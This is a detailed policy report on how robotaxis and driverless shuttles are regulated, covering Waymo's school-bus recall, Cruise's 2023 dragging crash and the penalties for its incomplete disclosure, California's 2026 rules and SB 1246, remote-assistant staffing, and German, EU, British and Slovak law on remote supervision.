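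The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It expected its inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a result in early 2027.

On 9 November 2026, almost a year after Waymo finished installing the remedy, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025 and that it would also look for the causes of these later incidents. As of January, only a small share of Austin's known violations had occurred after the update. Either many more followed, or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents.

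*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026". This is encouraging, but citations are an incomplete measure, since the first known incident, in September 2025, did not lead to one. American schools also close for much of the summer, so those eight months contain far fewer school days than an eight-month period without the summer break would.

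### Comparisons with human drivers

Waymo says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, pointed out in January that human drivers in Austin had once committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. Waymo's cars committed two dozen in about half a school year, which suggests roughly 50 in a full school year, or 0.5% of the human figure. Waymo therefore did better than those drivers only if its cars accounted for more than about one in 200 encounters with stopped school buses in the city. Peña also said that Waymo's cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, but that figure covers the whole country and may include buses that were not loading.

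He added that none of the Austin incidents involved a collision. With 24 illegal passes and no collision, one can be 95% confident only that the chance of a collision is below about 12% per pass, which is weak assurance when children may be crossing.

In the Santa Monica crash, a Waymo car hit a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. The child suffered minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, while a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, a car moving at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14 mph.

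The estimate for the human driver comes from Waymo's own model, which the company describes as peer-reviewed, but peer review of the model doesn't show whether Waymo applied it properly to this crash. The comparison also assumes an approach speed of 17 mph. A careful driver might have chosen 15 mph on a street with double-parked cars, a crossing guard and other children. At that speed, the braking that slowed the Waymo car from 17 to 6 mph would have stopped a car before it reached the child, if it had begun at the same point. Blad reports that NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at drop-off times, including whether they obey speed limits.

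Neither comparison says much about deaths. Suppose the 3,067 recalled cars each drove 200 miles a day for two months with the faulty release. They would have covered about 37 million miles. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, one would expect 0.44 deaths over that distance, and the chance of seeing none would be

e<sup>−0.44</sup> ≈ 0.64.

Even a release three times as deadly as the average driver would have about a 27% chance of causing no deaths before it was replaced. A company can pool results from many releases to get a larger sample, but a good average over several years may hide a bad version that was used for only a few weeks. Injuries and airbag deployments are more common than deaths, so counting them gives earlier warning. These counts can still mislead if the software prevents minor crashes more effectively than fatal ones.

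The human benchmark must also count the same kinds of crash. People often don't report minor collisions to the police, but a robotaxi company must report crashes to NHTSA, so comparing its crashes with police records can make the robotaxi look worse than it is.

### The AV 5.0 strategy and Congress

The federal government plans to develop a test of driving ability for automated vehicles. On 3 September 2026 the Department of Transportation published a national strategy, AV 5.0, for fiscal years 2026 to 2030. The strategy is non-binding guidance. The department's announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (2026), promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency", fewer regulatory barriers and support for American companies.

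The strategy does not change the division between federal and state powers. However, according to Holland & Knight, the department notes that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. A ticket from the Austin police can therefore contribute to a federal investigation. The department is also working to make traffic rules machine-readable, which could help a driving system apply each state's laws. It intends to encourage other countries to recognize American self-certification.

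For the competency standards, NHTSA plans to identify "behavioral competencies", the things an ADS must be able to do, and to assess them with objective, practicable and repeatable tests. It also wants metrics that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. For Waymo, one competency could be staying stopped for a school bus until the bus stops signaling. The test would have to keep the bus there long enough for the software to change its prediction, perhaps with other vehicles waiting behind.

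The work is at an early stage. The Office of Management and Budget listed an advance notice for October 2026, in which NHTSA would ask for public comments before drafting a rule. Legal 500 reports that NHTSA took two regulatory actions in late October, but they concerned tyres and lamps. NHTSA has also begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE affiliate to develop the standard, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026).

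NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of an automated driving system (ADS) objectively. In January 2025, NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary programme of evaluation and oversight. Because joining would be voluntary, the companies with the poorest evidence would have the least reason to take part.

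Congress could also impose binding duties. On 22 July 2026 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked it to make safety management systems mandatory and to lift limits on the number of vehicles that companies may deploy. He also asked for a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. His requests, as Mondaq quotes them, do not include safety cases. A mandatory safety management system would let NHTSA examine how Waymo's committees decide to release software. A safety case would go further by requiring Waymo to argue that the particular version was safe. Members of Congress have also introduced a bill on emergency scenes that includes enforceable performance standards for operators.

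### Acting afterwards or approving beforehand

Waymo's recall supports both sides of the argument over prior approval. Those who favour acting after a fault appears can point out that Waymo began to install its fix six days after deciding on it and finished within three weeks. If an authority had needed two months to review the fix, the cars would have kept the fault for longer or stopped running. Prior approval also needs a sound test, and NHTSA has not yet written one. A poor test could delay safer software while letting dangerous software through.

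Supporters of prior approval can reply that the faulty August release would have needed approval too. An assessor might have asked how the new predictions affected the older feature for priority vehicles, and whether cars still waited for school buses. Under the present system, children at bus stops were exposed to the fault before anyone outside the company could examine it. NHTSA began looking into the fault because of media reports, and it opened an inquiry into the remedy only after incidents continued.

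The reply is more convincing about the remedy than about the original fault. An assessor could have missed the fault, as Waymo's own engineers did, because it appeared only when an old feature interacted with new predictions at a stopped bus. By December, however, it was clear which behaviour to test. NHTSA could have asked for the test results and checked a sample of school bus encounters before treating the defect as fixed, without reviewing every release in advance. Waymo could still have installed an urgent repair immediately, but NHTSA would have had to decide whether the cars should run near schools until it finished those checks.

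## California's permits and the staff behind driverless taxis

Federal law lets Waymo release its software without approval, but in California the company needs two state permits to sell rides in driverless cars. The state has rewritten the permit conditions largely because of incidents in San Francisco, especially a crash in October 2023 and a power outage in December 2025.

### Two permits

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars may drive themselves on public roads. After testing with a safety driver and then without one, a company can apply for the deployment permit it needs to charge for rides. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing companies, separately decides whether the company may carry passengers. Each agency can suspend its own permit, and a company that loses its DMV permit cannot run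 driverless cars at all.

For years, suspension was the DMV's only formal sanction, and the agency hesitated to use it. In August 2023 the CPUC allowed Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to operate commercially around the clock. Within days, Cruise cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions, and one collided with a fire engine. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) recounts that the DMV let the service continue but persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

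By then, police and firefighters had been complaining for months. In June, a Cruise car had stopped a block from a mass shooting that wounded nine people. Crews got past it in the next lane, according to Streetsblog California's *Advocates Call on Congress to Put the Brakes on Reckless Autonomous Vehicle* (2023).

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise car without a driver hit a woman at Fifth and Market Streets and then dragged her along the road. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise engaged to investigate, reconstructed the crash from the car's data:

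1. The woman crossed against the signal as the lights turned green for traffic. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, in front of a Nissan with a human driver.
2. The Nissan hit her and threw her back into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.
3. The Cruise car steered right and braked, but it had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph when it struck her. It then stopped with her underneath.
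4. The software inferred that something had hit the side of the car. After such a collision it was programmed to pull over, travelling up to 100 feet to get out of traffic.
5. The car set off again and dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. It stopped for good because one of its wheels was turning abnormally, which the software treated as a fault in the car.

A camera on the car's left side showed the woman's legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It had tracked her correctly while she was walking but failed once she was in a position that few training images are likely to show.

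Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here the car had already stopped in a safe position. Moving from there would have been better only if nobody had been under the car. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that an impact had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. The software had no rule against driving on without checking, and it acted on its best estimate of what had happened in the collision.

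Remote staff could hardly have helped. At its top speed of 7.7 mph, the car would have covered the 20 feet in just under two seconds, less time than a person would have needed to understand the camera images they had just received.

### The suspension and the penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were not safe enough for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise staff had shown the DMV a video at a meeting the day after the crash. The DMV said that it saw only the car's first stop and learned about the dragging later, from another agency. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to review its conduct found that employees had meant to show the whole video but had trouble with their internet connection. The lawyers also found that the employees knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because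 they expected the video to show it.

Three authorities penalized Cruise in 2024 for incomplete disclosure. Cruise paid $112,500 to settle with the CPUC and $1.5 million under a consent order with NHTSA because its written crash reports had left out the dragging. It also agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine for providing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars every quarter. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It never regained permission to run cars without a driver in California, and General Motors stopped funding the service in late 2024.

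Under any permit system, the authority depends on the company for evidence about the company's own crashes, and this case exposed that weakness. The DMV acted once it had the full video, but for more than a week before that it had overseen the fleet without knowing the most important fact about the crash.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to a large part of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as the law requires, but in some cases they also sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that the signal was out. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. The company said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed and some cars waited in the street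 for an answer.

According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, Waymo's fleet stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor then called Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets. Waymo has since updated its software to handle such outages better.

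Each request was sensible for a single car, but the cars all faced the same unusual condition at once and relied on the same group of people. This could happen even if every car read the signals correctly. The same problem arises when a camera and a laser scanner both fail in smoke. A company that bases its staffing on an average day assumes that its cars will need help independently of one another.

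### When requests exceed the staff

Suppose a company has 60 cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and an assistant needs two minutes to deal with a request. The cars then make 30 requests an hour, which take

30 × 2 = 60 minutes,

and fill one assistant's hour exactly. If a power cut makes each car ask ten times as often, the cars make 300 requests an hour, or 600 minutes of work. The company now needs at least ten assistants.

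With only one, a queue forms. The assistant still answers 30 requests an hour. A car that is driving now makes five requests an hour, so the assistant can keep only

30 / 5 = 6

cars in motion. The other 54 stand in the street, and each stop lasts 54 / 30 = 1.8 hours, or 108 minutes, for an answer that takes two. The queue builds up fast: after half an hour about 50 of the 60 cars have stopped. The fleet makes no more than 300 requests an hour even at the start, but the delay is much greater than a tenfold increase suggests.

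Even ten assistants would struggle to keep up, because they would have no spare time and requests arrive unevenly. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and varying answer times, requests to a single assistant wait two minutes on average if the assistant is busy half the time, and 18 minutes if the assistant is busy 90% of the time. A company therefore needs spare staff on an ordinary day, and on a bad day it needs either many more people or cars that send fewer requests.

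Reducing how often the cars request remote help saves money, but it also removes a human check on the learned components. The value of that check depends on how accurate the remote assistants are. In Austin, one wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

### The rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV adopted the largest revision of its rules since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018. Unlike federal law, the revised rules require evidence about learned components. The *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* requires a company applying for a deployment permit to describe its safety case, including the evidence for "artificial intelligence safety", which it lists alongside functional safety (the subject of ISO 26262) and safety of the intended function (ISO 21448). The DMV may consult outside experts when it reviews the safety case.

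In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV explains that AI safety covers risks unique to machine learning and that no single overarching standard exists for automated driving systems. Companies therefore choose their own standards and explain how they applied them. They describe their evidence but need not submit all of it, since much of it is technical and voluminous. A reviewer might learn that a company tested its pedestrian-detection network on emergency scenes without seeing how many people the network missed.

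A company must also drive 50,000 test miles at each stage, or 500,000 for self-driving heavy lorries, which the new rules allow on California's roads for the first time. To change its permit conditions later, it must update the safety case and drive at least 25,000 more miles. These distances can reveal only frequent faults. Completing 50,000 miles without a certain kind of failure shows, at 95% confidence, that the failure happens less than about once every 17,000 miles.

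The DMV can now restrict a permit without suspending it, by reducing a fleet's size, area or hours, or by requiring a person in the car. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds limits on speed and on driving in bad weather. The department had to negotiate these measures with Cruise in August 2023.

Companies must also report "immobilizations," including whether the car blocked an emergency crew and whether several cars stopped at once. A stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, in person or remotely. A car that waits 50 minutes for a remote assistant and then continues by itself does not count. If the stops of December 2025 happened again, most might therefore go unreported, because the cars eventually completed their trips.

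### What police, firefighters and remote staff can do

AB 1777, a 2024 law, gave emergency officials new powers over driverless cars. The DMV wrote these powers into its rules, and they have applied since 1 July 2026. SB 1246, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, extends them from 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) contains the enacted text.

| | Since July 2026 | Added from July 2028 |
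|---|---|---|
| **Reaching a person** | Remote staff answer a dedicated telephone line, and a voice link in the car, within 30 seconds. | The company keeps enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions it has planned for. |
| **Clearing an area** | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of an official's message. | The company also acknowledges the message within two minutes. |
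| **Moving or stopping a car** | Remote staff can immobilize it, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. If the car has an override system, police and firefighters can use it. | Remote staff can put a commercial car without manual controls into neutral, move it as directed, or switch it off. |
| **Help at the scene** | The company has no duty to send anyone. | The company immediately sends a technician who can drive or tow the car away. |
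| **Remote assistants** | They need training and a driving licence, which may be foreign. | No new rule on location or licences. |
| **Remote drivers** | They need three years with a licence and no points for negligent driving. | They must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. |

The time limits apply only to the first response. A firefighter should reach someone within 30 seconds, but the rules do not say how soon the car must be out of the way. Likewise, the company has two minutes to send an order to its cars, which then have to find a way out, perhaps through traffic the emergency has caused. The 30-second rule would still have made a clear difference in December 2025, when a call was on hold for 53 minutes, more than 100 times the limit. The DMV cannot renew a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

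Police can also issue a "notice of noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer reports a danger of injury. The notices start on 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). They carry no set penalty. Police do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the department depends on the company to pass on notices about its own cars, which is strange after the Cruise affair.

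NHTSA's letter to developers of 8 July 2026 describes cars' failure to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones as a "functional insufficiency", the kind of failure that ISO 21448 covers (NHTSA, 2026). The agency also rejects the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It therefore expects the software to handle these scenes, whereas California's telephone lines and technicians deal with cars that are already in the way. The letter called developers to meetings by the end of the month, but it set no test or deadline for a fix and gave responders no powers.

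### What SB 1246 lost on the way

Earlier versions of SB 1246 went much further. One required at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three passenger cars. In the example above, 60 cars would have needed 20 people, twice the minimum for a tenfold surge and twenty times the minimum for an ordinary hour. The final law leaves the number to the company's own hazard analysis and capacity planning. It still requires that remote staff be able to respond immediately to every request, except when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off the car. It is unclear how strictly courts or the DMV will read "immediately", but taken literally it forbids queues like the one that formed in December 2025.

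The promise of help at the scene also became weaker in the enacted law. *No Driver, No Oversight*, from Senator Cortese's office, advertised a guaranteed on-site contact within 10 minutes. The law requires the company to send a technician at once but sets no deadline for arrival. The DMV has until July 2028 to write guidelines on reasonable arrival times, which must account for traffic, location and the chance of several incidents at once.

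An earlier version of the location rule required both remote drivers and remote assistants to be in the United States. Under the law's opening findings, anyone "providing remote input" must still be there, to limit communication delays, but the binding section covers only remote drivers. A company can therefore keep remote assistants abroad if they advise the car without steering it. Delay matters less for these assistants, since an extra fraction of a second does not endanger a car waiting at a traffic light that is out. Training is more important, as the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was already in the United States, in Michigan.

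### What companies disclose about their remote staff

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts questioned the companies about their remote assistants, then wrote to NHTSA on 31 March 2026. He reported that their policies, standards and qualifications "vary widely" and asked the agency to investigate (Markey, 2026). Waymo had told Congress that some of its assistants work in the Philippines. It also said about 70 were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

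An outsider can't tell much from that ratio without knowing how often cars request help, how long answers take, and how many extra people the company can call in during a surge. At the rates in the example, 43 cars would keep an assistant busy for 43 minutes an hour. If the cars requested help half as often, the assistant would have most of the hour free.

The DMV now collects some of this information. California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* requires companies to describe what triggers a request, how long a response takes and what the assistant can see. They must also give the average and maximum communication delay and explain how they tested that operations remain safe despite it. But companies submit this information as part of their safety case, and an average response time from ordinary days would not have predicted the December backlog. From 2028, companies must also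 send the DMV quarterly records of how they responded to fleetwide failures and to requests from emergency officials. The department will publish summary statistics for each company.

### Objections from companies and responders

Companies won several changes while the DMV was drafting its rules. The DMV aligned its definitions of remote assistants and remote drivers with SAE's and stopped collecting "disengagement" reports, which recorded each time a system switched off or a test driver took over. Companies had argued that these reports were burdensome and included harmless events, and the DMV agreed that they gave no meaningful insight into safety. This is reasonable, since a cautious test driver who takes over early would make a system look worse than a careless driver would.

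The main complaint about SB 1246 was that the legislature was interfering with work the DMV had nearly finished. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* pointed out that the department had taken public comments on three versions of its rules between April 2025 and February 2026. The objection applied more strongly to the early bill, which set a fixed staffing ratio, than to the law that passed. According to The Legal 500, developers did not actively support the law, but the amendments seem to have met at least some of their concerns.

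Cities and emergency services had the opposite complaint. Damon Conklin, who represents California's cities, argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026) that local crews could be left to deal with stalled cars because companies had no duty to send help. SB 1246 meets this objection, but not until July 2028.

Cities will then also be able to sue. A court may impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, so they exclude any time the crew has already spent on the telephone. In ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles, says that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little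 to a big company and that the follow-up is what matters. The new penalties are larger and rise with the number of cars. If 100 cars each obstructed emergency crews for more than 30 minutes during another power cut, the maximum would be $1 million. A court may reduce that if events outside the company's control contributed, and a company would probably argue that a power cut is such an event.

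## Remote supervision in German and British law

In California, remote staff work under a permit holder's safety case, and that company answers to the state for them. German law gives the person in the control room a legal role with personal duties. British law makes companies answerable and barely mentions the person at the screen.

### Three approvals before a driverless shuttle can run in Germany

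Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow Level 4 vehicles in approved areas. The details are in an implementing ordinance, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), amended most recently in May 2026. A driverless shuttle has to pass three gates:

1. The manufacturer obtains a vehicle permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). It submits a safety concept, an operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios, from which the KBA chooses. Drives in real traffic are compulsory.
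2. The keeper, meaning whoever runs the vehicle, marks out an operating area on a map, and usually a state authority approves it. The keeper must prove that a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres there at all times. A street with no mobile reception could therefore fail.
3. The keeper registers the vehicle, which requires both approvals and insurance. The registration certificate limits autonomous driving to the approved area.

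In a 2021 bill before the Bundestag, the German parliament, the government assumed that private citizens would not be keepers of self-driving vehicles for the foreseeable future. It expected the typical keeper to be a company, such as a bus operator.

For the first gate, the test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than vehicles driven by people. For example, it must not hit a cyclist who crosses its path at up to 25 km/h. The manufacturer must also test every dangerous scenario it has identified, at least in simulation, with a minimum of three combinations of settings, which is very few for a neural network.

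The KBA told the German parliament's research service that on 27 April 2026 no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 permit (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Autonomes Fahren*, 2026). About 250 vehicles had permits to test Level 3 or Level 4 functions, but a Level 4 test requires a supervisor on site. Germany therefore had no experience of remote supervision in regular service nearly five years after the amendment.

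### What the technical supervisor can do

The Road Traffic Act calls the remote person the "technical supervisor". The supervisor must be a natural person, so neither a company nor a computer can fill the role. They don't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The Act gives them two main powers.

The remote supervisor can deactivate the driving function at any time, and so can passengers. Before the software shuts off, the shuttle must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.

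The other power is to approve a manoeuvre. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the shuttle could pass it only by crossing a solid line. The shuttle stops in a minimal risk condition, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor must assess and approve the proposal, but only if the data make an assessment possible and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. The supervisor can also specify a different manoeuvre. In either case, the shuttle must itself check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone.

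The Act sets no time limit for the supervisor's answer. California's 30-second rule covers calls from the emergency services, so neither law limits how long a stopped vehicle may wait for an ordinary approval. The ordinance also sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor, although requests could queue up in Germany as they did in San Francisco.

If the radio link to the supervisor drops, or an intruder gains access to it, the shuttle must stop in a minimal risk condition. This protects the passengers, but if the vehicle has no steering wheel and pedals, only the supervisor can initiate its exit from this condition. If the link stays down, somebody has to go to the shuttle. The ordinance allows a person to steer such a vehicle with a handheld control at walking pace, from no more than six metres away. A mobile network failure could strand every shuttle in an area.

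Before ending a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must find out what triggered it and whether it was necessary. If the stationary vehicle endangers traffic, however, it must leave the road immediately, and the supervisor investigates afterwards from the recorded data. A duty to investigate first might have helped in the Cruise crash, where the software set the car moving again on its own.

### An engineering degree for the control room

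The qualifications are demanding. Under the ordinance of the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, a technical supervisor needs:

- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering;
- training by the vehicle's manufacturer;
- a driving licence for the class of vehicle, with no more than three penalty points.

Companies consider these requirements too high, according to a 2024 study by the research institute Fraunhofer IAO, summarised by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. The complaint has some merit, because an engineering degree helps someone decide whether a shuttle with a faulty sensor may continue but is little help in judging whether a cyclist might be behind a van.

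The ordinance partly allows for this. With the keeper's consent, the supervisor can use assistants who have three years' professional experience in transport or the motor trade. They need training from the manufacturer at least once a year, ending in a practical test with simulated malfunctions. Those who approve manoeuvres must also hold a driving licence. Assistants could therefore make most everyday decisions. The test would prepare them better for that work if it also included scenes in which nothing is broken but the picture is misleading.

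### EU approval and the limit of 1,500 vehicles

A manufacturer that wants to sell the same shuttle in several EU countries can use Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which sets out how authorities approve the automated driving system of a fully automated vehicle. Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can grant this approval, which is then valid throughout the EU. The regulation covers transport within a defined area, transport on a fixed route between two points, and automated parking.

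A vehicle with EU approval still needs the second German approval, in which a local authority approves the actual streets where it will operate. For EU approval, the manufacturer must show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in its operating area throughout its life. German law also requires a technical supervisor, whereas the EU regulation provides for a "remote intervention operator" only if the manufacturer's safety concept includes one. This operator is not allowed to drive the vehicle.

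The EU also caps the approval at 1,500 vehicles per type a year. Waymo's American fleet of about 3,000 cars would use up two years of that allowance. The European Commission explained in 2022 that only a few prototypes existed and that it wanted early experience before developing rules for larger series, which it planned to do by July 2024. In May 2026 the German Bundestag's Research Services still described the limit as in force. So far the Commission has begun to lift it only for valet parking. The digital industry association Bitkom and the supplier Continental want approval for large series. From 2027 UN Regulation No. 185 should offer manufacturers another basis for type approval.

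### Authorisation and responsibility in Britain

The first test in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies to the whole vehicle. The transport secretary may authorise a vehicle if it can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot pass the test by having remote staff watch every car, ready to brake, because the law would not treat those cars as travelling autonomously.

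Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives. It can be the carmaker or the software developer, but it must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. After the sale, it must ensure that the vehicle still passes the test. If a software update makes the cars run red lights, the government can order the company to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend the authorisation.

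Some authorised features need a "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so. This is the British version of the fallback user. While the feature is driving, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, for example for speeding or dangerous driving. They must still be fit to drive and are still responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts.

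The immunity can end with a takeover request, which the Act calls a "transition demand". The car must keep driving safely for a set period after the demand and must deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. When the period ends, the user is responsible for the driving again, even if they haven't taken the wheel. The Act leaves the length of this period to each authorisation.

German law treats the user of a Level 3 car less generously than British law treats a user-in-charge. The German user remains the driver while the system steers, although they may turn their attention away from the road. After a crash, the law presumes that the driver was at fault unless they prove that they took proper care. A British user-in-charge who was reading a newspaper before any transition demand would not have to prove anything in a prosecution for careless driving.

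Other features work without a user-in-charge, as in a driverless taxi. They require a licensed operator, which is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. This duty includes remote assistance. The operator and the self-driving entity may be the same company or different ones.

### What is in force in Britain

Much of the Act depends on further rules. The most important is the Statement of Safety Principles, which the government must use in deciding whether vehicles are safe enough. The Act requires the principles to aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. German law requires vehicles to be safer than those driven by people. The British standard may be stricter even though it accepts equality, because the German comparison can include drunk and exhausted drivers.

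The government called for evidence on the principles in summer 2025 and planned to consult formally on a draft in 2026. In December 2025 it opened a wider call for evidence on authorisation, operator licensing and investigations, and repeated its aim of putting the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no company will have the full duties of a self-driving entity or a licensed operator before then.

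In June 2025 the government announced that passenger pilots could start earlier, with companies running small taxi-like and bus-like services without a safety driver from spring 2026. A company needs a permit, which exempts its service from ordinary taxi and bus law, and a taxi-like service also needs the local licensing authority's consent. The permit is separate from authorisation, so running a pilot in London does not show that a company's cars pass the self-driving test.

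### Several cars on screen, one at the wheel

Slovakia's rules came into force on 1 December 2026. According to the transport analyst Jozef Drahovský, whose account the news site Refresher reports, a supervisor in a control centre in Slovakia may watch several cars at once but may drive only one. The distinction is sensible because remote driving requires continuous attention, but it doesn't settle who looks after the other cars while the supervisor is driving. The account also gives no maximum for the number of cars a supervisor may watch.

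In Slovakia, a supervisor must be over 18, have three years' driving experience and be trained by the manufacturer, but does not need an engineering degree. The company must test the vehicle, obtain a licence from the transport ministry after the police have given an opinion, and use only approved roads. A recorder stores data from 30 seconds before a safety event to 10 seconds after it, and this data must be available for two years. No car had yet obtained authorisation.

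### How the laws treat the learned software

Germany's functional requirements apply to both learned and hand-written software and do not mention machine learning. They do not specify a training set size or a permitted miss rate for cyclists. The manufacturer must show that its perception equipment copes with disturbed sensor data and bad weather, and use test-drive statistics to support its claim that the list of scenarios is sufficiently complete. Under the ordinance, ISO 26262 and a 2019 preliminary edition of ISO 21448 count as the state of the art for the safety analysis. The ordinance does not refer to ISO/PAS 8800, the standard written for AI.

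The KBA can still demand access to a manufacturer's "software and algorithms" as part of market surveillance. For a neural network, that access is useful only if the KBA can also run the network on test images, because nobody can tell from reading millions of parameters whether it will miss a cyclist.

After a vehicle has its permit, the KBA must also approve any change to it before use, including a retrained network. The association of German transport companies, VDV, objects that an update for passengers' comfort should not trigger a new assessment of the whole system if it leaves safety-relevant parts unchanged. That is reasonable for a cabin display but a poor argument for a retrained driving network, even if the aim was only smoother braking, because the effects of retraining are hard to limit to one behaviour.

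The British Act does not regulate the network separately either, but relies on the test for the whole vehicle and the company's continuing duty to pass it. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This could matter for learned components, because the company knows far more about their weak points than the authority does. If its engineers found that the network often misses cyclists beside vans, the company could commit an offence by not telling the authority.

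AI has no legal personality in Germany, Britain or Slovakia, but the responsible party need not be a human. Britain makes a company answerable, and in Germany the keeper who pays compensation can also be a company. In Slovakia, Drahovský infers from AI's lack of legal personality that a human always bears responsibility, which does not follow.

### A cyclist behind the van

Suppose the shuttle has stopped behind the delivery van and proposes to pass it in the oncoming lane. The supervisor sees an empty lane in the camera image and approves. A cyclist hidden by the van is riding towards the shuttle. The shuttle pulls out, its network detects the cyclist too late, and they collide.

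In Germany, the cyclist can claim compensation from the keeper without proving that anyone made a mistake. The keeper's insurer pays up to €10 million for injuries, twice the usual limit. A software failure is no defence, because German law counts it among the risks of operating the vehicle.

The insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer by arguing that the shuttle was defective, because it had to check the manoeuvre itself and did not block it. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because outsiders have limited access to the data and cannot easily prove a software fault. A new EU directive, which member states had to adopt by 9 December 2026, expressly counts software as a product and makes it easier for injured people to prove their claims in technically complex cases.

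The supervisor is personally liable only for negligence and, unlike a driver, does not have to disprove fault. Whether approving the manoeuvre was negligent depends largely on what the screen showed. If it was plain that the van hid part of the lane, the data did not allow a proper assessment, and the supervisor may have been negligent. If the display showed a reconstructed view from above in which the hidden area looked like empty road, the supervisor had no reason to doubt it, and whoever designed the display is at fault.

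German criminal law is harsher on individuals than on companies. A supervisor who negligently injures someone can be prosecuted, while a company can only receive an administrative fine because companies have no criminal liability. The supervisor who pressed the button is also easier to identify than the engineer who chose the training images.

In Britain, the insurer would also pay first, under a 2018 law on accidents caused by vehicles driving themselves, and could then claim against whoever was responsible. The shuttle was probably still driving itself in this sense, because a single approval did not give the supervisor control of its movement.

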